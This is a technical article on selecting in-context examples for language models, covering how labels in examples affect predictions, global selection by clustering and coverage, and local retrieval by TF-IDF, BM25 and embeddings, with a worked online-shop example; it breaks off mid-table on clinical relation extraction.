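# Choosing In-Context Examples for Language Models: Global and Local Selection from a Labelled Pool

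## What examples in a prompt do to a model's output

In in-context learning, a language model performs a task using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given all the text before it. When the prompt contains several solved cases of a task followed by an unsolved one, a likely continuation is the answer to the unsolved case. The method needs no fine-tuning (further training on data from the task). Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, count this among its main advantages, since many users have no access to the weights or lack the computing power to retrain them. An organisation that relies on the method often has far more solved cases than it would put in one prompt, so it has to choose among them, and its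 choice affects the model's answers.

Suppose an online shop wants to sort what customers type into its search box. The class *product* is for searches aimed at one particular item, *browse* for searches after a kind of item, and *help* for questions about an order or account. A prompt without examples could read:

```
Sort this shop search into product, browse or help.
gift card balance ->
```

With three examples it becomes:

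```
Sort this shop search into product, browse or help.
lego 10307 eiffel tower -> product
presents for a ten-year-old -> browse
where is my parcel -> help
gift card balance ->
```

The short version gives a model only the names of the classes. It doesn't specify whether a gift card counts as a product, or whether the reply should be one word or a sentence of explanation. The longer version shows what form the reply should take and gives some idea of what *help* covers, but none of its examples concerns gift cards. Adding the example "gift card not working -> help" would address that case directly.

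An example is an input together with its correct output. It is also called a "demonstration", "exemplar" or "shot" in many papers. Prompting is zero-shot when the prompt has no examples, few-shot when it has a handful, and many-shot when it has dozens to thousands.

### Notation and measures

Let E be the example pool, the labelled data from which examples come. It consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct output, which in a sorting task is a label. Let x* be the test input, the new case that needs an answer. A selection method takes from E a set S of n examples, and the model's prediction is

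ŷ = argmax over y of P(y | S, x*),

that is, the allowed label with the highest probability once the examples and the test input are in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting is the same formula with S empty. Where the output is free text, such as a database query, the model writes it piece by piece instead of comparing a short list of labels.

Ideally S would make the probability of the correct answer as high as possible. Nobody knows the correct answer at the moment of choosing, so every selection method works with some substitute for it. The commonest is similarity to the test input. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, such that texts with similar content get nearby lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which An, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, give as the standard recipe:

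sim(x*, x) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Here u and v are the embeddings of x* and x, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have similarity 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have similarity 0. Real embeddings have many more entries. Their similarity sometimes reflects the wrong features. For questions to be turned into database queries, An and colleagues found that selection by embedding similarity favoured examples that mentioned similar entities over examples that needed the same operations.

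Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most common score, but it is a poor guide to performance on rare classes. For a given class, precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. If 50 of 1,000 searches are really *help*, and a model labels 40 searches *help* and is right about 30, its precision on that class is 75% and its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two in one number. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, describes a case where accuracy misleads. A small classifier answered the messages it was sure of and passed the rest to a prompted model. Compared with prompting for every message, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but precision on the toxic messages, which the system was meant to find, fell by 7.3 points.

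### What an example can carry

An example can show the format of the answer, the set of possible labels, the kind of input to expect, and the rule that links an input to its label. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separated these kinds of information by corrupting each in turn. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Most prompts held 16 examples drawn at random. They ran each model with two methods: "direct", which scores each label given the input, and "channel", which scores the input given each label.

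| Change to the examples | What it damages | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set | The rule | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Unrelated sentences as inputs, with labels from the correct set | The kind of input | A further 3 to 16 points lower in most settings |
| Random English words as labels | The label set | 5 to 16 points below random labels for direct models, 0 to 2 for channel models |
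| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | The format | Close to zero-shot, or worse |

Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. With every label wrong, one of the models still kept 92% of the gain from examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned the rule in training and used the examples mainly to identify the task. If so, selection would largely mean finding typical inputs and showing every label. But the result already had exceptions. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and several of the direct models scored so close to chance on many datasets that bad labels could hardly lower their scores further.

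### Whether the labels matter

The finding has not held up as a general claim about language models. In the same year, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) showed that the effect of correct labels varied considerably with the set-up, including the wordiness of the prompt template and the size of the model. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) reran the random-label test on three model families and measured the probability given to the correct label as well as accuracy. Where examples helped, random labels almost always made the predictions worse, and the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, got worse on every task.

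They offer four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little damage. Accuracy can stay the same while the model's probabilities get worse. The damage grows with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues used only 16. Larger models react more, but only one of the models in the earlier study had more than 20 billion parameters. Accuracy on some of the tasks was near guessing level to begin with.

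Kossen and colleagues also tested models on a task that could not have been in their training data: identifying which of two of the paper's authors wrote a private message. All but one of the models did better than guessing, so those models must have learned the rule from the examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) gives similar evidence using altered arithmetic, such as swapping plus and times. Scores rose from about 20% with no examples as the number of examples grew towards 512, although the two smallest models failed to learn.

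Flipped labels are a harsher test than random ones because they follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the label words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) put 16 examples per class in the prompt and reversed every label, so that positive reviews, for example, were labelled negative. Accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, so the model mostly followed the reversed rule. Small models hardly changed their answers. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same dependence on size in later experiments. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, weakened the effect. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above the accuracy of random guessing.

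So in many models, the examples in a prompt only partly override what the model learned in training. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples from a set of film reviews. It scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so it followed neither the usual labelling nor the flipped one consistently. (The paper's headline "override rate" of zero can be ignored, since it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.) Kossen and colleagues found that confidence in predictions on flipped labels levelled off well below the usual level, however many examples they added. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.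 In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone worked badly on reversed yes-or-no answers, and fine-tuned models did much better. A shop whose *product* class means something other than what the word suggests would do well to rename it before adding more examples.

Labels with no prior meaning avoid that conflict and let researchers trace how a model infers the rule from the examples. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) did this in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that sorted sentences under invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". At each label in the prompt, the model stores the label together with the class of the sentence before it. At the test input, it works out the new sentence's class, matches it to the stored classes and copies the corresponding label. Replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class,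 while keeping the label, cut the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by less than a tenth.

That last result suggests that one correctly labelled example of a class works as well as another in two-class tasks with classes as different as animals and food, so selecting examples carefully may add little there. When classes are harder to tell apart, the choice of example sentences may itself determine how the model classifies a new one.

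The evidence that labels matter is fairly one-sided when examples are chosen for their similarity to the test input. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that putting random labels on such examples significantly reduced performance on almost all the datasets tested. Bodner's experiments from November 2026 measure the harm on current systems, mainly Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a closed list of options and returns a probability for each option. For example, given one bank customer's question and no examples, Jev gave 68% to the wrong class, "top-up failed". When the prompt included three similar questions with correct labels, it gave 99% to the right class, but with wrong labels on the same three questions, it gave 82% to "pending top-up". A rule picked this question from the 55 out of 800 that showed such a clear pattern,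 so it is not a typical case.

The broader test gave 30% of the pool plausible wrong labels, each taken from one of the three classes nearest the true one. Jev lost 7.0 points, six other decision models lost 12.6 on average, and a general chat model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, lost 11.7 on the one dataset tried. Four of the six did clearly worse than with no examples. Jev lost only 3.9 points when the wrong labels were drawn evenly from all classes, so the plausible mistakes a tired annotator would make do more harm. Bodner also found that deleting correct examples lowered performance by 13.1 points less than relabelling them wrongly, which supports dropping a doubtful example.

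### Good and bad prompts from one pool

A pool of 1,000 examples contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ different sets of eight, ignoring order, which also affects the output. These sets differ in which labels they show, how well they cover the inputs, how similar they are to a given test input and how many labelling errors they include.

Leaving a label out of the examples can greatly reduce accuracy on inputs of that class. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on inputs of the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. One model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were the same, but none when all eight were. Liu interprets this as the models treating the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers. The main results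 are for models without instruction tuning, and in one tuned model the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points. Still, random selection can easily miss a rare label. If 5% of the shop's pool is labelled *help*, a random set of eight has no *help* example about two times in three.

Scores can differ substantially from one random set of examples to another. *TraceLLM* (2026), on linking software requirements to related documents, tried five random sets and found that scores varied by 0.03 to 0.08, with some sets doing better than zero-shot prompting and others worse. In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), random examples gave one model an average recall of 0.422 on a set of programs, with a standard deviation of 0.373, so a single run is almost no evidence of how well the method works. Even the choice of a single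 example can affect results. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested five models on whether one sentence follows from another, and four of them mostly did best when the single example was a case where it does.

A few-shot prompt can also make a stronger model less accurate. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It was right on 92.9% of them with no examples, but on only 53.9% with the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt. With that prompt, it answered yes 98.7% of the time. This result covers one task and one prompt, and the comparison does not show which feature of the prompt caused the drop.

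### Global and local examples

Examples can be chosen better than at random in two broad ways. Global examples are a set G, used for every test input and chosen to represent the task as a whole. Local examples are a set L(x*), chosen separately for each test input x* because they resemble it. A prompt can hold either kind or both. If it holds both, S combines G and L(x*). Early work used fixed sets, written by hand or drawn at random, and Luo and colleagues describe retrieving examples for each input as a later development.

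Global examples are meant to supply what every input needs, which is the format, the full set of labels, the range of inputs and the rule in its ordinary cases. Local examples are meant to show how the rule applies to inputs similar to the current one. *Examples as the Prompt* (2025), a study from Amazon, describes global examples as giving an overview of the problem space and local examples as sharpening the boundaries between its parts. For "gift card balance", a global set would show typical searches from all three classes. A local set might include "gift card not working -> help" and "£50 gift card -> product", which have similar wording but different labels and so show where the boundary between those classes lies.

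Choosing examples that resemble the test input also carries risks. The nearest examples in the pool may all have the same label, which Liu found very harmful in small models, and a labelling error does more damage when the example is close to the test input. Resemblance accounts for only part of the gain from local examples. On items new to the study, Bodner's retrieved examples beat a fixed set of one example per class by 3.2 points, but they beat random texts with the same labels as the retrieved ones by only 1.8. In earlier development runs, those random texts alone produced 20 to 61% of the gain from retrieval. A good part of the benefit of local examples therefore comes from narrowing down the likely labels.

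## Global examples: a fixed set that represents the task

The simplest methods choose a global set G using only how close together the pool's texts lie as embeddings, how many texts there are of each kind and, where labels exist, the label of each text. These methods run once, before the first test input arrives, and most never call the language model. They therefore need little compute, but they don't test whether the chosen examples improve the model's answers.

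### Random and class-balanced sets

Random sampling gives every pool member the same chance of entering G. On average, the set then resembles the pool in topics, labels, lengths and every other feature, including those nobody measured, but a single small set can still differ greatly from the pool. Large sets are less likely to do so, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* that earlier work on many-shot prompting drew its examples at random.

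Class-balanced sampling gives each label about n/|Y| examples, where n is the number of examples and |Y| the number of possible labels, but it doesn't determine which examples to use. *TraceLLM* splits the pool by label, runs any selection method inside each part and combines the results. On its main dataset, where only 4% of the candidate links were real, balancing improved results with every selection method and every number of examples tried. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) puts two examples per class in all its few-shot prompts, but calls the best way to choose them an open question. The number of examples needed grows with the number of classes, so 80 classes with two examples each need 160. A balanced set also doesn't show how common each class is, which matters when class frequencies are skewed.

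### One example per cluster

Balancing by label does nothing for variety within a label. The usual remedy is k-means, which groups the pool into k clusters and takes one example from each:

1. Turn every input in the pool into an embedding.
2. Choose k starting centroids, for instance k pool members at random.
3. Assign each pool member to its nearest centroid.
4. Move each centroid to the average position of its members, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no member changes cluster.
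5. Put the member nearest each centroid into G, together with its label.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce the sum of squared distances between the members and their centroids. The algorithm can stop at an arrangement that is not the best one, so people usually run it from several starting points.

Often k is the number of examples wanted. *CompactPrompt* (2025) instead tries values from 5 to 50 and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how tight the clusters are compared with the gaps between them. Step 5 also has variants. *Automatic Demonstration Selection for LLM-based Tabular Data Classification* (2025) draws a random member from each cluster, and *ClusterFewshot* (2026) can take the member with the best measured score.

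Here is a pool of ten searches from the online shop. Their embeddings have only two entries, so each search is a point on a plane, and ordinary distance replaces cosine similarity.

| Search | Label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| lego 10307 eiffel tower | product | (1, 2) |
| toys for a two-year-old | browse | (2, 1) |
| wooden train sets | browse | (2, 2) |
| board games for adults | browse | (3, 2) |
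| where is my parcel | help | (8, 1) |
| change delivery address | help | (9, 2) |
| parcel arrived damaged | help | (9, 1) |
| gift card not working | help | (5, 7) |
| £50 gift card | product | (4, 8) |
| gift cards for teenagers | browse | (6, 8) |

Suppose k is 3 and the starting centroids are "board games for adults", "change delivery address" and "gift cards for teenagers". The four toy searches join the first cluster, the three delivery searches the second and the three gift-card searches the third. The centroids then move to (2, 1.75), (8.67, 1.33) and (5, 7.67), after which no search changes cluster. The searches nearest to these centroids are "wooden train sets", "parcel arrived damaged" and "gift card not working".

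A random draw of three usually covers the topics less well. Of the 120 possible draws, only 36 contain one search from each group, and 35 contain no gift-card search.

But the labels in the k-means set are *browse*, *help* and *help*. The set covers every topic but omits *product*, because the embeddings group searches by what they mention, not by what the shop should do with them. Liu's experiments showed how much harm a missing label can do. Running k-means separately within each class prevents this, but it requires the labels first.

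### Covering the pool

K-means looks for good centroids and only then for examples near them. A coverage objective scores the examples directly:

F(G) = Σ over x in E of max over z in G of sim(x, z).

Each pool member x is scored by its similarity to the nearest chosen example z, and the aim is to maximize the total score. This formula is also known as facility location because it fits the problem of placing a few warehouses near many customers. A second example almost identical to the first adds very little to the total, because the pool members near it already have a close representative.

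There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the standard method is greedy. It records each pool member's similarity to its nearest chosen example. In each round, it calculates how much each remaining candidate would raise the total of these similarities, adds the one that would raise it most, and updates the record.

For the shop's pool, suppose similarity is 20 minus distance. The greedy method first picks "board games for adults", which has the smallest total distance to the rest. It then adds "gift card not working" and "parcel arrived damaged", for a total of 190.8. Replacing "board games for adults" with "wooden train sets" would raise the total to 192.2, the highest possible. The method picked "board games for adults" first only because it is on the side of the toy group closest to the other two groups, and it can't make the swap later because it never removes an earlier choice.

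An example never adds more to the total when it joins a large set than when it joins a smaller part of that set, a property called submodularity. If similarities are also non-negative and adding an example never lowers the total, the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. This guarantee applies to coverage of the pool, not to the model's accuracy.

Two simpler objectives each use half of this idea. *TraceLLM* tested one that maximises the differences among the chosen examples. In the shop's pool, it would start with the two searches farthest apart, "parcel arrived damaged" and "£50 gift card", and then add "lego 10307 eiffel tower". This spreads the examples out well but tends to select extreme ones.

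The opposite approach picks the examples that are individually most typical, and it can do much worse than random selection. Zhang, Li and colleagues ranked pool members by how strongly the other members' texts, used as queries, would retrieve them, and put the top 128 in the prompt. Llama3-70B averaged 39.8 over nine datasets with this set and 54.0 with random examples. On a dataset of commands to a digital assistant, it scored 8.4 with this method and 44.7 with random examples. The commands chosen for that dataset included repeated requests for a reminder to call a relative.

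### Choosing which texts to label

Clustering and coverage need only the input texts, so they can also decide which texts to send to annotators. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, designed vote-k for this purpose. It links each unlabelled text v to its 150 most similar texts. A candidate u then receives a vote from every unchosen text that has u among its 150:

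score(u) = Σ over v of 10^(−c(v)).

Here c(v) is the number of v's 150 neighbours that are already in the chosen set. A text has a full vote if none of its neighbours has been chosen, a tenth of a vote if one has, and a hundredth if two have. Texts in crowded regions that the set does not yet cover therefore score high.

Vote-k fills a tenth of the labelling budget this way. Annotators label those texts, and the language model uses them as examples to answer all the others. The method then sorts the remaining texts by the model's confidence and divides them into equal groups, one for each text in the budget. It discards the most confident tenth of the groups and takes the highest-scoring text from each of the rest. A faster version, which fills the whole budget by votes without using the model, scored only 1.1 to 1.2 points lower on three datasets.

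Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten datasets, mostly with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With 18 labels, all the examples fit in the prompt, so this tested a fixed set. Vote-k beat random selection by 5.8 points on average, a relative gain of 12.9%. When they labelled 100 texts and retrieved the examples similar to each input, the gain was 5.2 points, or 11.4%. On six of the ten datasets, 18 texts chosen by vote-k did better than 100 chosen at random.

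The gain from vote-k depended on retrieval. When Su and colleagues instead drew prompt examples at random from the 100 labelled texts, the vote-k pool scored lower than a random pool, with 62.5 against 63.2 on a commonsense task and 35.6 against 43.8 on a dialogue task. The gain also tended to be smaller for larger models. On the commonsense task, it was 7.5 points for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 2.6 points for GPT-3.

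*IDEAL* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the votes with a simulation of how news spreads. It links each text to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a probability equal to the similarity of the two texts divided by the sum of the first text's similarities to all its neighbours. The simulation starts with a candidate set of active texts. Each newly active text gets one chance to activate each of its neighbours, and the process continues until no more texts are activated. The set's influence is the number of texts reached, and a greedy search adds whichever text raises influence most. If influence is submodular, the same lower limit of about 63% applies.

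IDEAL had the best average score in 17 of 18 comparisons with vote-k and random selection, across nine datasets and two budgets. It also chose its texts 7.8 times faster than vote-k. With 18 labels, it beat random selection by an average of 3.1 points. Vote-k's lead over random selection with 18 labels was only 1.7 points when Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran its official code on nine of the original ten datasets, whereas its developers had found a lead of 5.8 points.

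*In-Context Learning on a Budget* (Berger, Baumel and Stanovsky, 2024), a later study that proposed no method of its own, compared four ways of building a small labelled pool: choosing texts at random, taking one per cluster, using vote-k, and taking those closest to the centre of the data. The task was token classification, where the model labels every word of a text, for example as part of a person's name. For each test input, the prompt contained the five most similar examples from the pool. Across GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, no method was consistently best, and random pools did about as well as the others.

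Pools of only 220 labelled texts on one dataset and 138 on the other kept over 88% of the performance that the models reached with the full training set as the pool. A team with no labels could reasonably start by labelling a couple of hundred texts chosen at random. However, the result covers only this kind of task and a pool from which examples are retrieved, rather than a fixed prompt. With pools of about these sizes, GPT-4 also reached only 78% of the best fine-tuned systems' score in recognising names, and no more than 44% in parsing sentence structure.

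### How much better than a random set?

Methods that use only the layout fare no better in comparisons on more recent models. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) tested the coverage objective on five reasoning datasets. The table compares the result with others for fixed sets. Scores are averages over datasets, except for *TraceLLM*, which has F2 scores (like F1, but with more weight on recall) on one dataset, multiplied by 100.

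| Source | Model | Examples | Method | Score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Llama3-70B | 128 | k-means | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 128 | k-means | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | GPT-J | 18 | k-means | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | GPT-J | 18 | coverage | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Purohit and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | coverage | 60.6 | 61.6 |
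| *TraceLLM* | GPT-4o mini | 2 | diversity | 68 | 53 |
| *TraceLLM* | GPT-4o mini | 4 | diversity | 54 | 55 |
| *TraceLLM* | GPT-4o mini | 6 | diversity | 54 | 58 |

Most of the average differences are small, but results vary widely across datasets. The k-means gain on Llama3-70B comes mostly from one dataset of geography questions, where it led by 11.3 points; the average gain over the other eight is 0.4. The coverage set of Purohit and colleagues beat random examples by 11.8 points on word problems about tables but lost by 16.9 on questions about financial reports. The one striking success, selecting two examples for diversity in *TraceLLM*, disappeared with four examples. That result also came from a single pair, so repeated runs can show that this pair works well but not that the method would find one as good in another pool.

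The spread between random sets can also make a method look better or worse than it is. Zhang, Xia and colleagues drew three random sets of 18 examples for a paraphrase recognition task, and accuracy ranged from 39.8% to 68.8%. With three sets chosen by their own method, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 63.7%. The method's average was 5.6 points higher, but the best random set beat all three of its sets. Because 67% of the training pairs were paraphrases, a model that always answered "equivalent" would probably have beaten the average of every method tested.

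Low variation between runs does not show that a method chooses good examples. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) reports a variance of 4.2 to 5.7 for random sets of one to five examples, and at most 0.7 for methods based on similarity or diversity. Such methods choose nearly the same examples on every run, whether or not those examples are good. A fair test must also vary the pool, as Su and colleagues did by repeating their selection on three random subsets of 3,000 texts. On the commonsense task, vote-k with 18 labels ranged from 64.8 to 71.1 and random selection from 57.4 to 66.4, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

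Scores vary much less between random sets when each set has 128 examples. On four datasets, Zhang, Li and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Selection still matters in long prompts, since their own method, which uses training signals from a smaller model, beat random sets by almost five points on both large models. The layout of the embeddings is a poor guide to these better sets.

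### Where the layout misleads

One likely reason is that embeddings capture topic even when the label depends on something else. For example, when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the answer for a pair about museums can be yes, no or neither. On a standard dataset for this task, k-means scored 49.7 with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 58.2 for random sets, and it also scored below random selection in the tests on GPT-J. But topic can't be the full explanation, because k-means gained 3.3 points with Llama3-70B on the same dataset.

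Outliers cause a different failure. Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?*, point out that k-means is sensitive to them, gives every cluster equal importance and ignores overlap between clusters. Suppose someone types "qwertyuiop" into the shop's search box and its embedding lands at (15, 15). K-means squares distances, so this one point has a large effect on the clustering. The best arrangement of three clusters now gives it its own cluster and merges the toys with the gift cards. The prompt then contains "qwertyuiop", a delivery search and "board games for adults", with nothing on gift cards.

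The coverage objective is less likely to select outliers, because choosing "qwertyuiop" would cover hardly anything besides itself. The greedy method still selects one search from each of the three groups. Methods that reward diversity are more likely to select outliers, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that vote-k did so when they plotted its selections. An easy precaution is to discard the texts least similar to the rest before selecting. Su and colleagues discarded 10% of texts this way, though only for fine-tuning, and vote-k went from 2.1 points below random selection to 2.8 above on the commonsense task. This step can also remove rare but genuine cases, so someone should read the discarded texts.

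No selection rule can make up for a pool that doesn't represent real use. If the shop collected its searches in December, examples that represent the pool will mostly represent Christmas shopping. Su and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mismatch with Amazon reviews. Vote-k reached 56.3% when the pool and the test reviews came from the same mix of users, but 39.0% when they came from different users. Its lead over random selection was wider with different users, but that recovered only a fraction of the loss.

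Unlabelled real inputs, if available, can guide the choice of examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) runs k-means on the test inputs and selects the pool members most similar to the centroids. These form the fixed part of a prompt that also holds retrieved examples. The shop could cluster last week's searches and find the labelled December searches nearest each centroid. If even the nearest one is far away, the pool has no suitable example for that cluster, and the shop can label searches from it next.

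## Local examples: retrieving cases that resemble the input

The basic method for choosing local examples is nearest-neighbour retrieval, which works like this:

1. Before any test input arrives, turn every pool input into a form that a program can compare quickly, such as an embedding or a list of word counts, and store the results.
2. Turn the test input x* into the same form.
3. Score the similarity between x* and each pool member.
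4. Take the k members with the highest scores.
5. Write them into the prompt with their labels, followed by x*.

Retrieval doesn't use labels until the last step. For "gift card balance", the three nearest searches in the shop's pool of ten are the ones about gift cards, which happen to have three different labels. In a larger pool, the three nearest could just as easily all be labelled *help*.

A system can guarantee variety by retrieving the nearest few examples from every class, but many of these will have little to do with the input. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared this method with retrieving the nearest examples regardless of class, using political texts. One task was to sort sentences from party manifestos into 49 categories. With two examples from each category, 98 in all, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 51.3 (averaged over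 categories in proportion to their size). It scored 55.1 with the eight nearest examples overall and 54.3 with the 98 nearest. Retrieval regardless of class was weaker for rare categories. The eight examples included the correct label for 84% of all sentences, but for only 66% of those in the rarest third of categories.

### Words, spelling and meaning

The oldest similarity scores count shared words. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", gives more weight to rare words:

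score(x*, z) = Σ over words t in x* of idf(t) · tf(t, z).

Here tf(t, z) is how often the word t occurs in the pool member z. The weight idf(t) is larger when fewer pool members contain t. A common choice is the natural logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of pool members and n is the number that contain t. In a pool of 1,000 searches, a word found in 50 of them has a weight of 3.0, and a word found in five has a weight of 5.3. If "balance" is rarer than "gift" in the pool, sharing "balance" with the test input raises a search's score more than sharing "gift" does.

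BM25 is a refinement that many search engines use. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) retrieves examples with this version:

BM25(x*, z) = Σ over t in x* of idf(t) · f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b |z| / L)).

In this formula, f is the number of times t occurs in z, |z| is the length of z in words, and L is the average length in the pool. The constant k₁ limits the credit for repetition. With k₁ = 1.5 and a text of average length, a word that occurs ten times adds only 2.2 times as much to the score as a word that occurs once. The constant b, between 0 and 1, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long texts, which contain more matching words by chance.

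String distance compares characters rather than words. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Parcle" is two replacements away from "parcel", while a word count treats them as unrelated. But "lego 10307" is only one replacement away from "lego 10207", which would be a different product.

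| Score | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF and BM25 | Shared words, above all rare ones such as names and product codes | Synonyms, misspellings and word order |
| Edit distance | Typing errors and small variations in wording | Paraphrases, and close matches inside a much longer text |
| Embedding similarity | Similar content in different words | Often exact codes and numbers, and the steps needed to find the answer |

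Retrieving examples with BM25 sometimes works better than using embeddings. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested both on semantic parsing, the task of turning requests into formal commands or queries. With eight examples per prompt, Codex, a large model trained on code, averaged 53.4% with embedding similarity and 60.9% with BM25. The words of a request such as "the smallest state bordering Texas" strongly indicate which commands it needs, and an embedding that represents the whole sentence as one list of numbers can lose some of that detail.

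A system can also run both kinds of search and merge the rankings. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) does this to find documentation for an agent that works with building data, and the same technique works for examples. Reciprocal rank fusion scores each item by summing 1/(c + rank) over the lists, where c is usually 60. An item ranked third in two lists scores 0.032, higher than the 0.029 for an item ranked first in one and twentieth in the other.

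### Searching a large pool

Exact search compares x* with every pool member. Gupta and colleagues capped their pools at 44,000 examples. With embeddings of 768 numbers, one search of a pool that size takes about 34 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. Pools of many millions need approximate nearest-neighbour search, which skips most comparisons but sometimes misses a close match.

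One common design divides the pool into clusters with k-means. The program compares x* with the centroids, then searches only the nearest few clusters. With a pool of 10 million split into 4,000 equal clusters, searching ten of them takes about 29,000 comparisons instead of 10 million. The program misses any neighbours in the clusters it skips, so searching more clusters takes longer but finds more of the true neighbours. Another design links each pool member to some of its neighbours. The search starts at one member and keeps moving to a linked member closer to x* until there is none.

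### From GPT-3 to clinical notes

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) established retrieval for in-context learning in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* They first tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions, giving it either the ten training questions nearest to each one or the ten farthest, with their answers. GPT-3 got 46% right with the nearest and 31% with the farthest.

They then tested their method, KATE, on five datasets. KATE found neighbours using embeddings from RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, either unmodified or fine-tuned on other sentence tasks. The table also gives the results of copying the neighbours' answers without using GPT-3, by majority vote for the film reviews and from the single nearest example for the other datasets.

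| Task and measure | Examples | Random | Copied answer | KATE, plain RoBERTa | KATE, best fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 3 | 88.0 | 50.2 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Describing table cells (BLEU, overlap with a reference text) | 2 | 28.4 | 14.1 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Natural Questions (exact answers) | 64 | 28.6 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions (exact answers) | 64 | 41.0 | 23.9 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
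| TriviaQA (exact answers) | 10 | 59.2 | 26.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

Retrieval clearly beat random selection on most tasks, but on TriviaQA it did worse until fine-tuning made the embeddings better suited to comparing questions. The same fine-tuning slightly lowered the scores on tables and film reviews. For the reviews, embeddings from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on sentiment worked best. Retrieval's scores on Natural Questions also rose when the pool grew from 1,000 to 70,000 questions. Random selection hardly benefited, since a larger pool does not make a random example any closer to the input.

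Some retrieved examples helped by showing GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. When GPT-3 was given random examples and asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, it named the Library of Congress. The retrieved examples included questions answered with a person, such as where the name "Jack Russell" came from. With these, GPT-3 correctly named Melvil Dewey.

*Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (Aidynkyzy, Dikenelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent measurement. The task is to classify the relation between two marked terms in a sentence from a hospital record, using eight relations such as "treatment improves medical problem" or "test reveals medical problem". The pool had 1,500 sentences and the test set had 500, in English and in a Turkish translation. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

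| Language and selection | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, random | 82.2 | 84.0 | 68.2 | 84.2 |
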